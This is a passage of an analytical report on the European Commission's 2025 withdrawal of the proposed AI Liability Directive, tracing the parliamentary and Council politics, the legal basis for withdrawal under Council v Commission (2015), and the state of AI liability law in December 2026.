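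The Internal Market Committee (IMCO), which had to give JURI an opinion, was already hostile to the directive. Its rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), wrote in his January draft that adopting it "at this stage is premature and unnecessary". Several political groups criticised the proposal heavily in the committee's debate on 28 January, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Opponents argued that new rules would hurt business and that the EU should first see how the Product Liability Directive worked.

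### The announcement of 11 February

Eight days after Voss opened his consultation, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025. The annexes, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), list the AI Liability Directive as number 32 of 37 pending proposals that the Commission intended to withdraw within six months. The Commission gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach.

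The promise was weak because the Commission set no date for the assessment. The Commission also used identical wording for a regulation on standard essential patents, which protect technologies that an industry standard requires, and nearly identical wording for two other proposals.

Kroet reported in the Euronews article *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, described the listed proposals as sometimes stuck for many years and doubted that they would progress in 2025. He also called the list an invitation to debate. If the Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on a proposal, they might persuade the Commission to keep it.

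The phrase "many years" fits most of the list better than it fits the AI Liability Directive, which was 28 months old. The Council had spent more than half of that time waiting for the AI Act. The Commission cited the lack of a foreseeable agreement for 22 of the 37 withdrawals, and 16 of those 22 proposals dated from 2018 or earlier. Age alone did not decide which proposals were withdrawn, since the Commission kept some much older ones, including a 2013 proposal on air passengers' rights and a 2018 proposal to end seasonal clock changes.

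### Why the Commission acted when it did

Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called the decision a "surprise move", and Coulter's *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit* (2025), published by the start-up news site Sifted, called it a "surprise twist". These reactions are consistent with a late addition to the list, but they do not establish when the Commission decided.

News of the withdrawal came out as the AI Action Summit in Paris was closing. US Vice President JD Vance had criticised the EU's digital rules there as a barrier to innovation, and some readers inferred that his speech had prompted the withdrawal. The Commission could have added the proposal to its withdrawal list at the last minute, but the timing does not show that the speech was the cause, and the proposal had been in trouble for months. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an article on the constitutional law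 blog Verfassungsblog, accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

Whether or not Washington had asked for the withdrawal, it suited the Commission's own aim of cutting legislation. At the same summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that "we have to cut red tape". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission presented the whole work programme as a way to reduce administrative burdens.

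Voss told the IAPP that the reason for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists" who saw any liability rules as a threat to their business models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed the withdrawal. In the statement Coulter quoted, it attributed the decision to concerns among industry, member states and members of the Parliament. Industry clearly wanted this outcome, but Voss was guessing at the Commission's motive, and a trade group has an interest in presenting a decision it likes as a response to its concerns.

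Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, supported the withdrawal, but it is also unclear whether she initiated it. She defended it in public, and one of its critics, the Green member Sergey Lagodinsky, named her among its proponents. The Commission's justice department gave the Parliament the first official explanation. According to Bird & Bird, Ioana Mazilescu, an official in that department, told IMCO on 18 February that the main reason was the difficulty of the file.

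The stated reason is believable because many governments had spoken against the directive in November 2024. But it does not explain why the Commission stopped in February, when a willing presidency was in office and Voss's consultation was under way. The drive for simplification explains the timing better than anything else on record, without assuming any secret intervention.

### The case for keeping the directive

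Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". On LinkedIn, he accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". He argued that 27 national liability systems would suffocate European start-ups and smaller companies. Large companies can more easily pay for legal advice in every country, so his argument about smaller companies has some force. But the directive would have left much of the variation between national systems in place, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* points out.

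Voss also argued that the directive would cost companies nothing until an AI system caused harm, whereas the AI Act imposes duties in advance. The BDI, the federation of German industry, disagreed, warning that an excessive liability framework could push companies to do more than the AI Act requires, which would slow innovation. Companies do adjust to the risk of a lawsuit before anyone sues, so Voss understated the cost. But that adjustment is also how liability rules prevent harm, and the BDI's objection does not show that the extra caution would be wasted.

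Lagodinsky made the most detailed case for the directive. Lagodinsky (2025), in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, argued that investors dislike uncertainty, and that companies could not know which national rules a judge would apply or how inventive the judge would be. He rejected the claim that existing EU laws covered the same ground, and gave four kinds of case that he thought they missed:

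- AI damages professional tools in a professional setting.
- A company fails to instruct users adequately.
- Harm results from the way someone deploys a system that has no technical fault.
- A private person uses generative AI to write an application, which then harms somebody else.

The first and third examples are good, since the Product Liability Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and applies only to producers. The second is weaker because a court can consider a product's instructions when deciding whether the product is defective. In the fourth, the AI Liability Directive might not have helped the victim much, because the Commission had largely exempted private users from the presumption.

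Brando Benifei, who followed the file in JURI for the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, expressed disappointment, Bird & Bird reported. Civil society and consumer groups wrote to Virkkunen in April to ask for new AI liability rules that would fill "legal gaps". Their request did not depend on the 2022 proposal, which some academics who agreed about the gaps thought inadequate. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that neither the Product Liability Directive nor national law could satisfactorily resolve cases such as a discriminatory hiring tool or a fatal error by a diagnostic system, but that the Commission's proposal had been too cautious. One reason, given in the Maastricht article, is that a law that begins with proof of fault does little to help a patient if nobody can tell whether a doctor, a hospital or a developer was at fault when an opaque medical system failed.

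### Opposition within the Parliament

Voss lacked the support of his own political group, the EPP. Andreas Schwab, another German EPP member, backed the withdrawal at the IMCO meeting on 18 February and said more time was needed to see how the AI Act would work, according to Euronews' *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap AI liability rules* (2025). The committee nevertheless decided to continue with its opinion. Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* reported that the centre-left, the left and the Greens wanted to continue with the proposal, while the EPP and the ECR broadly favoured dropping it.

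In March, IMCO was still examining a proposal that the Commission meant to withdraw, under a rapporteur who also wanted it dropped. Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve* (2025) called this a "singular situation".

Peter Craddock, a partner at the law firm Keller and Heckman, also doubted that losing the directive mattered much. He told the IAPP that a victim of AI discrimination could still sue under national law and that differences between countries did not usually lead to massive differences in outcome. Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, thought that governments might each fill the gap in their own way and raise companies' legal costs, above all for small firms, though neither she nor Craddock gave figures.

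### Virkkunen before the Legal Affairs Committee

JURI questioned Virkkunen on 9 April. Kroet reported her defence of the withdrawal in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. Virkkunen argued that member states would have implemented the proposal, a directive, in different ways, and that she preferred regulations. She also argued that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its digital rules before proposing anything new.

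Virkkunen's first argument better supports a different law than no law, because without the directive national rules remain as different as they were. The Commission had chosen a directive in 2022, and the Parliament's own study had recommended a regulation in September 2024, so she could have offered to replace the text. Her second argument explains why she did not, but it also meant delaying any new proposal until the AI Act applied.

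Voss replied that a true digital single market needed liability rules regardless of the trend towards simplification. Lagodinsky said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons given and that the Commission had to consult the Parliament and the Council. Two members of IMCO, Svenja Hahn of the liberal Renew group and Diego Solier of the ECR, backed the Commission. Hahn argued that product liability and national law already gave consumers enough ways to claim. Agence Europe titled its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

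On 20 May IMCO adopted its opinion by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*), asking JURI to propose that the Parliament reject the directive. The opinion did not bind JURI, but Šefčovič had invited the Parliament to show that it wanted to work on the proposal, and one of its committees had now opposed it.

### Poland, Denmark and the formal withdrawal

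No comparable vote took place in the Council. Euronews understood in February that the Council had no plans to discuss the withdrawal, even at working party level. The Polish presidency's overview note of 3 March 2025 lists the meeting held on 11 November 2024 under Hungary's presidency as the most recent one on the file, and adds only that the Commission intended to withdraw the proposal. Poland's second note, issued on 6 June, contains the same entry.

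Poland's notes therefore show no sign of its interest in the file. The presidency had about six weeks to work on the proposal before the Commission's announcement, and afterwards it had little reason to spend experts' time on a text that might be withdrawn by August. The insolvency directive had better prospects. The leaders of the member states had asked in March for quick agreement on it, and ministers reached a general approach in June.

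Denmark, one of the most vocal opponents of the proposal in November 2024, took over the Council presidency in July 2025. The six months that the Commission had given itself ended in August without a withdrawal. The withdrawal came on 6 October, in a notice in the EU's Official Journal. The Council of the European Union's *Overview of the current legislative proposals under the Danish Presidency* (2025) recorded it four days later and mentions no Danish meeting on the proposal. The next Danish note, which the Council issued on 4 December, no longer lists the proposal.

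The same notice withdrew the proposed regulation on the assignment of claims. The Parliament had adopted a position on that proposal in 2019 and the Council a general approach in 2021, but their negotiations had been stalled since March 2022. A Council position would therefore not have guaranteed the AI Liability Directive's survival.

### The power to withdraw a proposal

The EU treaties do not explicitly say that the Commission may withdraw a proposal. The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Council v Commission* (2015), case C-409/13. The Commission had proposed a regulation that would let it approve financial assistance to non-EU countries by itself. The Parliament and the Council wanted to keep deciding each case through legislation. As they prepared to finalise a deal in May 2013, the Commission withdrew the proposal, and the Council sued.

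The Commission decides whether to propose a law and what to put in it, and it may alter the proposal until the Council acts. The Court concluded from these powers that the Commission may also withdraw the proposal during that period. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) explained that the period ends once the Council has approved the Parliament's first-reading position, because the law is then adopted. In any later readings, the two institutions work from their own positions and no longer formally from the Commission's proposal.

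The Court also held that the power to withdraw a proposal is not a veto over legislation. The Commission must tell the Parliament and the Council its grounds and, if one of them challenges the decision, support those grounds with "cogent evidence or arguments". Because the institutions owe each other sincere cooperation, the Commission must also take the Parliament's and the Council's concerns into account before it withdraws a proposal. In the 2013 case, the Commission had repeatedly warned that the planned change would defeat the purpose of its proposal. The Court accepted that ground and dismissed the Council's challenge.

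A year after the judgment, the three institutions added provisions on withdrawal to their agreement on better law-making. According to *The Commission's power to withdraw legislative proposals and its parliamentarisation*, these bring withdrawals into the institutions' regular planning, so that the Parliament can discuss them in advance. For the AI Liability Directive, the Parliament had eight months to do this, between the work programme and the Official Journal notice.

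The Council had not acted on the AI Liability Directive, so the Commission had the power to withdraw it. It is less certain that the Commission's reason for withdrawing would have survived a legal challenge, because the 2015 judgment concerned two institutions that were about to agree, whereas here the Parliament and the Council seemed unable to. A challenger could have argued that the Commission had predicted failure before the Parliament had voted, and had given its reason in only three words. The Commission's case seems stronger. It could have pointed to three years of Council meetings that produced no mandate and to IMCO's call for rejection, and it could have answered any accusation of a veto by saying that there was no agreement to block.

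### The vote not to sue

The Court never had to rule on the withdrawal. On 3 December 2025, JURI voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend that the Parliament not seek its annulment, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). The committee voted behind closed doors, and the minutes do not list how each member voted. Voss attended, but his vote is not public.

The lopsided result looks odd because many committee members had criticised the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reported for MLex that solid centre-right opposition was decisive, and that progressive members gave up the challenge to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit. That lawsuit was probably the one over standard essential patents, which Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge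 next week*, had described as similar. The Commission had given the same reason for withdrawing both proposals, so a defeat over AI liability could have weakened the patents case. The vote is therefore poor evidence that 20 members agreed with the Commission.

### The law in December 2026

The Commission has not visibly acted on its promise to consider another approach. The Council of the European Union's *Overview of the current legislative proposals under the Cyprus Presidency* (2026), dated 4 March, shows no sign of a successor, and the file history in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* ends with the vote of December 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* describes a further study for the Parliament, which proposes liability without fault for high-risk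 AI, possibly through a regulation. That would go well beyond the text that governments found excessive in 2024.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law, and its new rules cover products placed on the market after that date.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If Virkkunen's condition still holds, and the EU must fully implement the Act before it proposes new liability rules, a successor to the AI Liability Directive may be years away.

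A job applicant rejected by a recruitment filter therefore has to rely on her own country's law, including its rules against discrimination. The AI Act's duties to use relevant input data and keep the filter's logs do not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027, so for another year she cannot accuse the employer of breaching them. Even if the AI Liability Directive had passed, she could have based a claim under it on few of those duties before then.
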